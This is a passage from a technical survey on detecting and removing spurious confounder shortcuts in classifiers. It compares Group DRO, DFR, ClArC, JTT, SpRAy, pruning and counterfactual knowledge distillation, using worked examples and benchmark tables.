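The comparison must stay within one class because the confounder and the class are correlated. Take the two-number embedding used earlier, z = (αc, βk), where c is the causal feature and k the confounder. Within one class c is constant, so the difference between the averages lies exactly along the confounder's axis. If the developer pools both classes and the confounder agrees with the label in 98% of images, the difference is proportional to (0.96α, β). Removing that direction would also remove part of the causal feature, and most of it if α is larger than β. Delzer and Bender add that, even with a good estimate, the projection is harmless only if the confounder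 and the causal feature lie in roughly perpendicular directions.

The table shows where each method needs group labels. For the two ClArC methods, the validation column describes how Delzer and Bender chose the settings.

| Method | What it changes | Labels for fitting | Labels for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All weights | Every training image | Yes, to choose the penalty and stopping point |
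| DFR | Last layer | A balanced set, usually from the validation data | Yes, to choose the penalty |
| P-ClArC | Activations at one layer | Images of one class with and without the confounder | Yes, to choose the layer and the way to estimate v |
| RR-ClArC | Layers after the chosen one | The same as for P-ClArC | Yes, for the same choices and λ |

### How well the methods work with enough labels

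Group DRO and DFR work well when labels exist and every group has plenty of examples. The DFR paper compares them on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI has the same kind of sentence-pair task as *UNMASK*, with negation words as the confounder. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the confounder is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

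| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

On CelebA, both methods raise worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points and lower average accuracy by only two to four. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses both as baselines for a new method, which shows that researchers still treat them as standards to beat. It lists 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for Group DRO, and 92.1% and 86.9% for DFR, all taken from earlier papers rather than newly measured.

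The methods also take little computing time. In Delzer and Bender's experiments with 800 training images, DFR finished within a few passes through the data. P-ClArC took seconds to estimate a direction and usually a minute or two to fine-tune the network. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes, but even the longest run took less than two hours.

However, the minority groups in the benchmarks are much larger than the ones in those experiments. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds, 1,387 in CelebA and 1,521 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. Still, one of Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO models was 15.4 points less accurate on the 56-image group in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

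### Why the labels are missing

The most basic reason labels are missing is that nobody knows what the confounder is. The organisers of PASCAL VOC could not have labelled the source tags on horse pictures, because for years they didn't notice them. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often unrealistic to expect developers to know the confounder in a complex field, because identifying it takes both technical expertise and deep knowledge of the subject.

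Researchers who build a dataset around one confounder can still run into others. Delzer and Bender designed their version of Camelyon17 around staining, but a few images from one hospital also had a black bar across them, and in one version of the dataset all of these images showed healthy tissue. In their CelebA-Blond data, background colour also seemed to be linked to hair colour. They had no labels for the black bar or background colour, so they couldn't measure how the corrected classifiers performed on the groups defined by either cue.

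Even if the confounder is known, someone has to label it. Garg and colleagues call the annotations for Group DRO expensive, and Delzer and Bender consider manual labelling infeasible for large datasets. Rare groups add to the work. If a minority group makes up 2% of a class, an annotator has to inspect about 5,000 images of that class to find 100 members of the group.

The effort of labelling also depends on the confounder. Anyone can spot a watermark, and software can measure the size of a follicle once someone has outlined it. But recognising a subtle flaw in how a tissue slide was prepared may take a pathologist, whose time is already needed for diagnoses.

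Some confounders also don't divide naturally into groups. The background brightness in the Square dataset runs from 0 to 1, and Delzer and Bender split it at 0.5, so backgrounds of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different although they look almost the same. Many follicles lie close to the boundary between "small" and "big", and irregular shapes are hard to assign to either. Balancing the two halves ignores differences within each half, so some of the shortcut remains if the brightest backgrounds still tend to accompany bright squares.

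In other cases, the information existed once but isn't available to the developer. Camelyon17 is useful for research on shortcuts because its metadata include the hospital that supplied each slide. A collection assembled from the web may have lost the origin of its images, a laboratory may never have recorded its scanner settings, and a hospital may be unable to share a patient's recorded sex or ethnicity for privacy reasons. Annotators can recover a missing attribute only if it is visible in the image.

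Even existing labels can be wrong. CelebA has 40 attribute labels for each of its 202,599 pictures, but some are inconsistent or inaccurate. Software can try to infer missing group labels from a classifier's behaviour, but this is unreliable when the confounders are complicated.

### How quickly the groups run out of images

Suppose a developer has 1,000 images, 500 in each class, and a confounder agrees with the label in 98% of each class. The two majority groups have 490 images each and the two minority groups have 10 each. If the developer sets aside 20% for validation, each minority group keeps about eight images for training and two for validation.

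Delzer and Bender fixed the numbers at exactly eight and two. With a purely random split, a given minority group would have no validation images about 11% of the time, and at least one of the two groups would be missing about 20% of the time. It would then be impossible to compute the average group accuracy (AGA).

If DFR must draw its balanced set from the training data, it can use only 4 × 8 = 32 of the 800 images. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the networks had usually memorised these 32 images already, so retraining the last layer on them changed very little. DFR did better on the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

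This comparison is somewhat unfair to DFR. The original procedure trains a new last layer from scratch, preferably on images the network has not seen, whereas Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the existing layer on training images. They acknowledge that reusing training images probably weakened the method, but a held-out set would have the same shortage of minority images, because all of them would have to come from the original ten. They also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

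P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can use all the majority images of a class to estimate their direction, but they have only eight minority images to compare them with. Any feature those eight happen to share, such as a similar pose or background, becomes part of the estimated direction.

A second confounder makes the problem much worse. Suppose it also agrees with the label in 98% of images, and that within each class the two confounders are independent. There are now eight groups, one for each combination of class and two confounder values. The expected numbers are:

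| Images in which | Share | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both confounders agree with the label | 0.98 × 0.98 | 960.4 |
| Only the first disagrees | 0.02 × 0.98 | 19.6 |
| Only the second disagrees | 0.98 × 0.02 | 19.6 |
| Both disagree | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.4 |

The expected 0.4 images that break both correlations are split between two groups, one for each class. About two thirds of such datasets would contain none of these images, and only about 3% would contain at least one in each class. The developer would need about 50,000 images to expect ten in each of the two groups. If a group is empty, DFR can't build a set with equal numbers from all eight groups, and Group DRO can't compute a loss for that group. Bender and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of methods that rely on groups.

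A developer can sometimes work around an empty group. The developer could train a linear probe only on the roughly 40 images in which exactly one confounder disagrees with the label, using equal numbers of each kind. In these images, the two confounders always indicate opposite classes, and each matches the label in half of them. No weighted sum of the two predicts the label better than guessing, so the probe has to rely on other features. This avoids the empty groups but leaves very few images for training, and it requires labels for both confounders.

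### Choosing settings with two images per group

Developers also use group labels to choose which corrected classifier to keep. The best settings vary between datasets, so developers typically try many and keep the classifier with the best AGA or worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With two images in each minority group, this choice depends heavily on luck.

A poor classifier that gets 30% of minority images right has about a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of getting all four minority validation images right. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender considered 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to estimate the direction, two ways of estimating it and three ways of summarising the activations, which makes up to 156 combinations. If all 156 were this poor and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one had a perfect minority score would be about 72%. Errors are rarely independent,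 so the real chance is probably lower. A good classifier that gets 90% of minority images right would miss at least one of the four about 34% of the time, so a poor one could easily score higher.

The choices in Delzer and Bender's experiments went wrong in this way. On the asymmetric version of CelebA-Blond, where only blond men are rare, P-ClArC had its best validation score when they applied it right after the first layer, but its best test score at the sixth position. On the follicles, the version they selected had a test AGA of 76.6%. A version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have reached 81.1%, but its validation score was lower. Even the smallest group in the follicle data has about a dozen validation images, so a few more images per group don't solve the problem.

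RR-ClArC was even more sensitive to its settings. Small changes could alter the results drastically, and Delzer and Bender searched values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million. Among the 20 versions with the best validation scores on the follicles, some did worse on the test set than the uncorrected classifier. Validation scores predicted test performance better on Square, where the features are so simple that two images can represent a group reasonably well.

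Group DRO and DFR are less exposed to this problem because they have fewer settings. Delzer and Bender tried five values of one penalty for Group DRO and tuned only the stopping point for DFR. They suggest that this helps explain why Group DRO's results were steadier than RR-ClArC's.

Moving minority images from the training set to the validation set would leave fewer for training. Estimating a group's accuracy to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 100 images from that group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the developer needs a validation set of about 10,000 images, which is ten times the whole dataset in this example.

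## Can a shortcut be found or removed without labels and without new images?

A developer who has neither group labels nor new images still has the original images, their class labels and the model. Researchers have used these to guess which group each image belongs to, to look for the confounder inside the model, and to remove parts of the model that may carry it. Each method assumes something about how shortcuts behave, because data alone cannot show which feature is the confounder.

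### Why data alone cannot identify the confounder

Suppose each image in a dataset shows a circle or a star, in red or purple, and has the label A or B. Shape agrees with the label in 98% of the images, and so does colour. The annotators may have sorted the images by shape and made a few mistakes, while most circles happened to be red, or they may have sorted by colour and made just as many mistakes. Either way of labelling could produce exactly the same images and labels. Any procedure that receives only the images and labels gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them, however many images of the same kind it receives.

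A feature that always matched the label would look like the causal one, but this clue is useful only if the labels contain no errors and the confounder sometimes doesn't match them.

Some researchers hope to get around the problem by dividing the data into *environments*, such as hospitals, and keeping only features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If nobody recorded the environments, an algorithm has to invent the division, and the ambiguity returns. Take 100 images from each class. In each class, shape and colour both agree with the label in 64 images, only shape agrees in 16, only colour agrees in 16, and neither agrees in 4. One can divide each class into two halves in either of these ways:

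| Division | Half | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 80% | 100% |
| A | Second | 80% | 60% |
| B | First | 100% | 80% |
| B | Second | 60% | 80% |

In division A, shape has a stable relation to the label and colour looks spurious. The roles are swapped in division B, which uses the same images.

*ZIN* (2022) makes this choice using additional information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The method learns to assign examples to environments from this information alone. It looks for the assignment under which a single shared classifier performs worst relative to classifiers fitted to each environment separately, and trains the shared classifier to close that gap. The additional information helps only if it rules out misleading divisions. If it allowed both A and B, the algorithm would again have no grounds for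 choosing between them.

### Treating a model's mistakes as minority examples

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, stops early, and then trains a final model with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and uses its loss on each example to set the weights for training another model. Both methods assume that the first model relies mainly on the confounder, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples.

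Garg and colleagues calculate how well this works. Let p be the share of examples in which the confounder agrees with the label, and suppose the first model's answer matches the confounder in all but a share ε of cases. The model then gets a majority example wrong with probability ε and a minority example wrong with probability 1 − ε. The share of minority examples among its mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

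With p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up about 72% of the mistakes but only 5% of the data. If p is 0.98 and ε stays the same, their share of the mistakes falls to 50%. If ε is 0.5, minority examples are no more common among the mistakes than in the whole dataset.

A network that has memorised its training set, as most of Delzer and Bender's did, makes no mistakes on it for JTT to use, so JTT has to stop training its first model before that happens. The examples this model gets wrong also include mislabelled ones, and giving those more weight teaches the final model the wrong labels.

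JTT still achieves much of what Group DRO does. Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for JTT, taken from earlier papers. These are about four and eight points below their figures for Group DRO. JTT needs no group labels for training, but those results depend on group labels in the validation set. Garg and colleagues describe several other methods that infer groups, and not all of them need such labels:

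| Method | How it guesses the groups | Group labels for validation |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Mistakes of a model stopped early | Yes |
| EIIL | The division of the data that most violates a test of stability | Yes |
| GEORGE | Clusters of an ordinary model's embeddings | No |
| ExMap | Clusters of heatmaps | No |
| XRM | Confident mistakes of two models, each on the half of the data it did not train on | No |
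| Neural classification trees | Mistakes over repeated rounds of training | No |

Garg and colleagues introduce the last of these. After each round of training, their algorithm moves correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, and trains a separate output for each branch. At prediction time, the branch with the highest output determines the class and an estimate of the image's group. The algorithm uses the lowest validation accuracy among these estimated groups to decide when to stop adding branches. In their experiments, 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, both minority groups, ended up in hard branches. These figures don't measure how many other difficult images ended up there too.

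### Clustering embeddings

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for minority examples by their position in the embedding space. They assume that the confounder is a stronger feature than the causal one and so pulls minority examples towards the wrong class.

The two-number embedding used earlier, z = (αc, βk), shows when this happens. If the confounder k agrees with the label c in a share p of images, the average embedding of the positive class is (α, (2p − 1)β), and that of the negative class is the same with both signs reversed. A minority image of the positive class has the embedding (α, −β). It lies closer to the wrong average when

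(2p − 1)β² > α²

With 98% agreement, β² has to be only about 4% larger than α². A probe trained on completely confounded data misclassifies the minority images when β² > α², which is almost the same condition. In this simple model, the method can therefore find the minority group in nearly all the cases where the shortcut does the most damage. If the confounder is weaker, no image lies closer to the wrong average, and the method cannot separate the groups.

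Once it has separated the groups, the method averages each one and gives the averages equal weight, which cancels the confounder and leaves (α, 0) for the positive class. It then learns to rescale each coordinate to move the embeddings towards these corrected averages, and trains a new classifier on the rescaled embeddings. The encoder stays frozen. Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by an average of 20% over ordinary training across four image and text benchmarks and a medical dataset.

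Rescaling coordinates works in the example because the confounder has its own coordinate. In a real embedding, one coordinate may carry both features, and shrinking it would weaken both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an unknown bias always requires an assumption. They criticise methods that treat simple features such as colour as spurious, because those methods fail when the task changes from recognising coloured digits to recognising their colours. Li and colleagues' own assumption would also fail if the causal feature were stronger and images lay near the wrong average for some other reason, such as blur.

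### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (*SpRAy*) groups images by the reasons for the model's decisions. Lapuschkin and colleagues published it along with their discovery of the source tags on horse pictures. SpRAy assumes that heatmaps look different when the model uses a shortcut than when it uses the causal feature.

The procedure first computes a heatmap h for every image, often at reduced resolution. It then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength such as

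exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to 1 for similar heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones (σ sets how quickly it falls). From this network of links, a standard calculation called spectral embedding gives each image a few coordinates that place strongly linked images close together. An algorithm or a person then marks out clusters, and someone who knows the subject decides which of them represent a shortcut.

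Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply the missing group labels. Besides the datasets described earlier, they used CelebA-Smiling, where the task is to recognise a smile and the confounder is the opacity of a watermark in the corner. The table shows what share of the images SpRAy placed in each minority group belonged there.

| Dataset | Confounder | Correct in the two minority groups |
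|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 100% and 82% |
| Follicles | Size | 76% and 63% |
| CelebA-Smiling | Watermark opacity | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17 | Staining | 73% in one, no usable result in the other |
| CelebA-Blond | Recorded sex | No usable result in either |

SpRAy worked reliably only on Square. On CelebA-Smiling, it put 30 images in a minority group that had 10 members, and only 6 of them belonged there. The minority groups were tiny, so their heatmaps may have had too little in common to form a cluster. More noticeable features could also dominate the clustering, as the black bar did on Camelyon17.

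Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried different network layers and many other settings, and the best layer varied by dataset. They knew which confounder they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

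Poor labels can make a correction harmful. On the follicles, DFR reached an AGA of 82.7% with the true labels but only 76.1% with SpRAy's. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. On Square, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), though the two sets of labels were almost identical. This difference is probably due to luck in choosing settings with two validation images per minority group.

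Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also object that SpRAy's clusters do not show which image regions belong to the shortcut. They compare the examined model's heatmaps with those of two other models. One predicts a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex, and the other predicts the class after training on data roughly balanced for that attribute. They treat regions that the examined model shares with the attribute model, after accounting for the balanced model, as evidence of a shortcut. They found several distinct patterns within a single dataset. The comparison requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it can describe how a model uses a known confounder but cannot discover an unknown one.

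### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search the model's activations for directions that carry the confounder. They use a separate "audit" set with class labels but no group labels.

For each class, one method cuts patches from images the model assigns to that class and records the model's activations for each patch. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each patch's activations as a sum of a few shared "concept" vectors with non-negative weights. In Waterbirds, one concept might correspond to a bird's features and another to the sea.

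The next step is to find out which concepts would correct the model's mistakes. For each misclassified image with activations a, they compute

a′ = a − d∇L(a)

where L is the classification loss and d a step size. This changes the activations, not the model's weights, in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. A waterbird that the model has missed still has the features of a waterbird, so if the change adds a concept, it is probably a missing background. When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the change should remove the water. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates: how often the step adds it to missed members of the class, and how often the step removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class. (Cases that go the other way count against it.)

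In the experiments, the classifier after the chosen layer is linear. With two classes, the gradient step therefore moves every misclassified image of a class in the same direction, which depends only on the classifier's weights. The probe thus depends on both whether the classifier counts a concept as evidence for the class and whether the misclassified images lack it. A causal feature that is hard to see in some images could also meet both conditions.

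To test the concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted those scoring above 0.55 from the activations, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, and random removal gave 45.4%. That last figure has an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the CelebA result is weaker evidence that the method picked the right concepts.

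They chose the threshold and other settings partly by checking which Waterbirds concepts showed backgrounds, so the Waterbirds result depends more on knowledge of the confounder than the method itself does. They reused the same settings for CelebA. The concepts they removed there correlated only weakly with recorded sex and seemed to represent hair shape and length. Sex affects many parts of a face, so small patches may capture only some of the cues the model uses.

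The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, and an audit set with the same strong correlation as the training data may contain few. Vitry and colleagues tested it on two ResNets and a small network, all trained for the task. It would need some adaptation to work on a foundation model's embedding, because the factorisation requires non-negative activations and many encoders produce negative values.

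### Why projection can fail

Once a developer has a direction v for the confounder, scaled to length one, the simplest correction is projection, which is P-ClArC without the constant it adds back:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

Projection assumes that v contains all of the confounder and none of the causal feature.

Suppose instead that the encoder represents the confounder in two places:

z = (c, 3k, 2k)

If the developer removes only v = (0, 1, 0), the result is (c, 0, 2k). A new probe trained with the smallest possible weights on completely confounded data then scores images in proportion to c + 4k, so it still misclassifies every image in which c and k disagree. Removing the direction (0, 3, 2)/√13 would solve the problem. P-ClArC's way of estimating v would find this direction, but it requires labels. A search that returns one concept at a time may find only part of it. Removing a single direction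 also may not be enough. If the average embeddings of three hospitals form a triangle, removing one direction flattens the triangle to a line, along which at least two hospitals remain distinguishable.

Now suppose that z = (c, k), but the developer's estimate of v leans towards the causal feature. Projection leaves only one number for each image. This number is 0.8c − 0.6k if v = (0.6, 0.8), and 0.6c − 0.8k if v = (0.8, 0.6):

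| Class c | Confounder k | After removing (0.6, 0.8) | After removing (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

With the better estimate, the sign still gives the right class, but the two majority groups (the first and third rows) lie so close together that a little noise would mix them up. With the worse estimate, the sign is wrong for both majority groups, and no other cutoff classifies all four groups correctly.

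Even with a perfect estimate of the confounder's direction, removing it also removes some of the causal signal if the encoder represents the two features in overlapping directions. When the cosine similarity between them is 0.6, 80% of the causal signal remains. At 0.95, only 31% remains. This limit comes from the embedding itself, since any linear probe completely unaffected by the confounder loses the same part of the signal.

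With true group labels, P-ClArC improved AGA in all nine of Delzer and Bender's test settings, though usually by less than retraining on counterfactual images did.

### Pruning what clean data does not use

In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) try to remove a shortcut without finding it first. They consider a developer who receives a trained model and a small set of images in which the confounder never appears. Heatmaps for these images don't reveal the shortcut, because nothing in the images triggers it. Linhardt and colleagues assume that the parts of the network these images barely activate may serve a shortcut, so they weaken those parts.

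In the simplest version, each connection has an old weight w_old, and the method chooses the new weight w that minimises

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw²

where a is the activation of the neuron that feeds the connection and E is the average over the clean data. The first term keeps the connection's contribution on clean images close to what it was, and the second makes the network less sensitive in general. The solution is

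w = w_old × E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

With λ = 1, a neuron's outgoing weights shrink to 90% of their original size if its average squared activation is 9, and to about 1% if the average is 0.01. A neuron often responds to both causal and spurious features, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same scaling to the main directions in which the clean activations vary. Linhardt and colleagues choose the amount of pruning without group labels by using the strongest setting that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the original.

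In one experiment, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The model was 92.4% accurate on ordinary test reviews, but only 50% accurate when every review ended with that sentence. After pruning with 2,000 reviews, these figures were 90.1% and 88.8%. The shortcut seems to have come from the way the model splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine". No shortcut developed when the added sentence didn't contain "unrefined".

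Results on images were more mixed. Some images in a skin-lesion dataset contain coloured patches that the classifier associates with harmless moles. When the researchers pasted such a patch onto every test image, PCA-EGEM improved accuracy by more than ten points. Retraining the whole network on the clean images barely helped. On a task with mountain bikes, where the shortcut was a grey frame, neither pruning nor any of the alternatives improved accuracy on images with the frame.

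Pruning can also remove features that are useful but rare in the clean data. On CelebA, the pruned classifier identified more of the blond men and of the blond people wearing neckties, but fewer of the blond people wearing hats or in blurry pictures. Hair is hard to see in those pictures, so the original model had relied on weaker cues. BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight* on the paper lists reducing this side effect as a goal for future work.

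PCA-EGEM mainly requires a clean set of images, and someone has to know or guess that the set is clean. For a confounder such as staining, which every slide has in some form, the staining must hardly vary across the set, as in slides of both healthy and cancerous tissue from a single hospital. Balancing the groups in a set from two hospitals would not be enough, because the activations would still vary with the staining and the method would preserve the network's sensitivity to it.

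## How does counterfactual knowledge distillation correct a classifier?

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects a classifier, the *student*, using information that the data lack. This information comes from a *teacher*, a person or another model that can recognise the classes. A counterfactual explainer changes training images until the student's prediction changes, and the teacher judges whether each changed image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the change has exposed a shortcut, and CFKD adds the changed image to the training data with its original label. Bender and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and developed it further in their 2025 paper.

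### One image, step by step

In CelebA-Blond, few of the blond people are men. Suppose the student correctly classifies a photograph of a blond woman from this dataset as blond. The explainer receives the opposite class, "not blond", as its target and looks for a small, realistic change to the photograph that makes the student predict that class.

If the new image shows the same woman with dark hair, the causal feature has changed and the student's new prediction is correct, so the teacher marks the image as a true counterfactual. If the new image instead shows a blond man and the student classifies him as not blond, the prediction has changed although the hair colour has not. The teacher marks this image as a false counterfactual, and it is added to the training set with the label "blond".

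The teacher only has to decide whether the person is still blond, without knowing that sex is the confounder or even noticing what changed. This helps when the change is hard to see. In one of the 2023 experiments, the confounder was a slight shift in the whole picture's brightness. Bender and colleagues found it hard to tell from an example what the explainer had altered, but the correction still worked.

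An edit may also change only part of a confounder. The CelebA-Blond counterfactuals in the 2025 paper added or removed makeup before correction, and changed the hair only afterward. A picture of a blond woman with her makeup removed still shows a woman, but training on it under the label "blond" makes makeup a less useful cue. A later round can then expose another cue.

The full procedure, as Bender and colleagues (2025) set it out, repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

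1. For each training image, choose a class other than its label and generate a counterfactual for that class.
2. Have the teacher judge whether the counterfactual is true or false.
3. Add each false counterfactual to the training data under the original label.
4. Retrain the student on the enlarged training data.
5. Measure the student's feedback accuracy, a score based on the teacher's judgements.

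At the end, the developer keeps the student with the best feedback accuracy.

The two-number embedding used earlier, z = (αc, βk), shows why false counterfactuals are useful training examples. For a blond woman, c and k are both +1, and a student with weights u and v gives her the score uα + vβ. Changing only k, to −1, lowers the score to uα − vβ, which is negative when vβ is larger than uα. The student misclassifies real blond men under the same condition. The explainer can therefore flip the answer by changing only the confounder exactly when the student makes this error. Each false counterfactual is an image that the student currently gets wrong, unlike the real minority images that it has memorised.

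A counterfactual that barely crosses the decision boundary would move the boundary very little, so in 2023 Bender and colleagues continued each search until the student was 80% confident in the target class. Searching further would make the false counterfactuals more informative but less and less related to the original image.

### What happens to true counterfactuals

Descriptions of CFKD differ on whether to add true counterfactuals to the training data. The 2023 algorithm adds both true and false ones, giving the true ones the target label. The text of the 2025 paper describes the same step, but its algorithm adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender also used only false counterfactuals in their experiments, and Bender and colleagues (2026) discard the true ones.

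According to Delzer and Bender, true counterfactuals usually fall into the majority groups and would make the imbalance worse. To flip the answer of a student that relies almost entirely on sex, the explainer has to change the person's apparent sex. If it starts from a blond woman and also darkens her hair, the result is a dark-haired man, who belongs to a majority group. Darkening her hair alone would produce a dark-haired woman, who belongs to a minority group, but the student would not change its answer.

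This reason weakens as the student improves. Once hair colour affects the student's answer, some true counterfactuals will be dark-haired women, and discarding them wastes correctly labelled minority images.

### Filling a rare or empty group

Suppose a training set has 490 blond women, 490 non-blond men, 10 blond men and 10 non-blond women. If half of the majority images each yield one false counterfactual that fully changes the person's sex, each minority group grows from 10 images to 255. The confounder, sex, then matches the label in about 66% of images instead of 98%, and their correlation falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. If every majority image yielded one, the correlation would almost disappear.

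DFR can only reuse the same ten blond men, while the generated men have the poses, lighting and backgrounds of hundreds of different photographs. Bender and colleagues (2025) describe the enlarged minority groups as being as rich as the majority groups, with only the confounder flipped. That holds only if the edits are clean, and a man made from a picture of a woman may, for example, keep her hairstyle.

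In the generated images, the men are blond and the women are not, which reverses the correlation in the real photographs. If the generator leaves visible traces, a flexible network could keep the shortcut for real photographs and use the opposite rule for generated ones. Delzer and Bender retrained only the student's last layer, which makes it less able to learn such a rule, and they measured success on real images.

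CFKD can start without minority images because it makes them from the majority images. Bender and colleagues (2025) report that it still worked on Square and CelebA-Smiling when the confounder matched the label in every image. The four remedies that rely on group labels can't work in that case.

However, a generator trained on the same images then has to produce a combination that those images don't contain. Brightening a background or fading a watermark is probably easier than generating a blond man would be if every man in the training data had dark hair.

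In principle, CFKD can also correct several shortcuts at once, because an explainer can make several counterfactuals of one image that each change a different feature. Delzer and Bender made four per image, but they labelled and evaluated only one confounder at a time. Tasks with many classes are harder because each counterfactual covers a change from one class to one other, and the number of possible changes grows from two with two classes to 90 with ten.

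### The teachers

Bender and colleagues tried several kinds of teacher.

A *human teacher* sees the original image and its counterfactual side by side in a web interface and clicks a button to accept or reject the change. The teacher must know the subject but needs no training in data science. For the follicles, the researchers ran three rounds of 100 counterfactuals with a human teacher in 2023. After the correction, the explainer flipped the classifier's answer by removing granulosa cells instead of changing the follicle's size. The researchers had no unconfounded test set then, so these counterfactuals were the only evidence that the correction had worked.

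Judging 4,000 counterfactuals one by one, four for each of 1,000 images, takes more than five hours at five seconds each. The 2023 paper reduces this work with a *SpRAy teacher*, which arranges the counterfactuals on a two-dimensional map according to what the explainer changed. An expert then draws boxes around clusters of invalid changes. In the 2026 paper, a teacher can instead judge a whole direction of change at once.

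An *oracle teacher* is a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. The method discards a counterfactual if the oracle and the student put it in the same class, and adds it to the training data if they disagree. An oracle can label thousands of images and always gives the same image the same label, so Bender and colleagues (2025) used one in most of their experiments.

A *mask-based teacher* checks where the image changed. Someone first marks each pixel +1 if it belongs to the causal feature and −1 if it doesn't. The teacher multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by this mark and adds up the results. A positive total means most of the change was in the causal region.

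This rule can fail when the causal region is small. Suppose an image of 64 by 64 pixels contains a square of 8 by 8 pixels. If the square brightens by 0.5, it contributes 64 × 0.5 = 32. If the background darkens by 0.01, it contributes −4,032 × 0.01, or about −40. The total is negative, although the square was the main thing that changed. The rule also can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as hair colour and hair length.

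Finally, a *random teacher* keeps or discards each counterfactual with equal probability and serves as a control.

Bender and colleagues (2025) compared the human, oracle, mask-based and random teachers on Square, using one round of correction. The first three all improved the student, the oracle most, while the random teacher reduced the student's accuracy to chance. The shortcut agreed with the label in only 80% of images (a correlation of 0.6), so this test doesn't show how the teachers would compare on the much stronger shortcuts in the main experiments. In the 2023 paper, the human, SpRAy and oracle teachers gave similar results at full correlation, on CelebA images with the brightness shift.

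A short calculation shows how a bad teacher does harm. Let φ be the share of counterfactuals that are false, and suppose the teacher misjudges a share e of both kinds. Among the images that join the training data, the share with a wrong label is

(1 − φ)e / [φ(1 − e) + (1 − φ)e]

If 90% of the counterfactuals are false and the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, only about 1% of the added labels are wrong. Once the student has improved and only 10% of its counterfactuals are false, the same teacher mislabels half of the added images. For a random teacher, e is 0.5 and the share of wrong labels is 1 − φ, because every true counterfactual that it keeps gets the wrong label.

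Bender and colleagues conclude from the random teacher's failure that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images. But the random teacher also adds wrong labels, which ordinary augmentation doesn't, so it is a harsher test than just adding images. The DiffAug results are better evidence for their conclusion. DiffAug varies the images with the same diffusion model but ignores the student's predictions, and it left AGA unchanged on three of the five datasets.

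### Choosing a student by feedback accuracy

A developer who repeats the procedure needs to know which round produced the best student. Validation accuracy rewards the shortcut, and AGA requires group labels. Bender and colleagues therefore introduced *feedback accuracy* in 2023:

Feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

The explainer makes the counterfactuals from validation images, and the teacher accepts those it judges to be true. If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 counterfactuals before correction and 160 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 15% to 80%. The student's answers then depend much more on changes the teacher considers relevant.

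Unlike AGA, this measure weights every validation image equally. With 200 counterfactuals, its standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the choice depends much less on luck than with two validation images per minority group.

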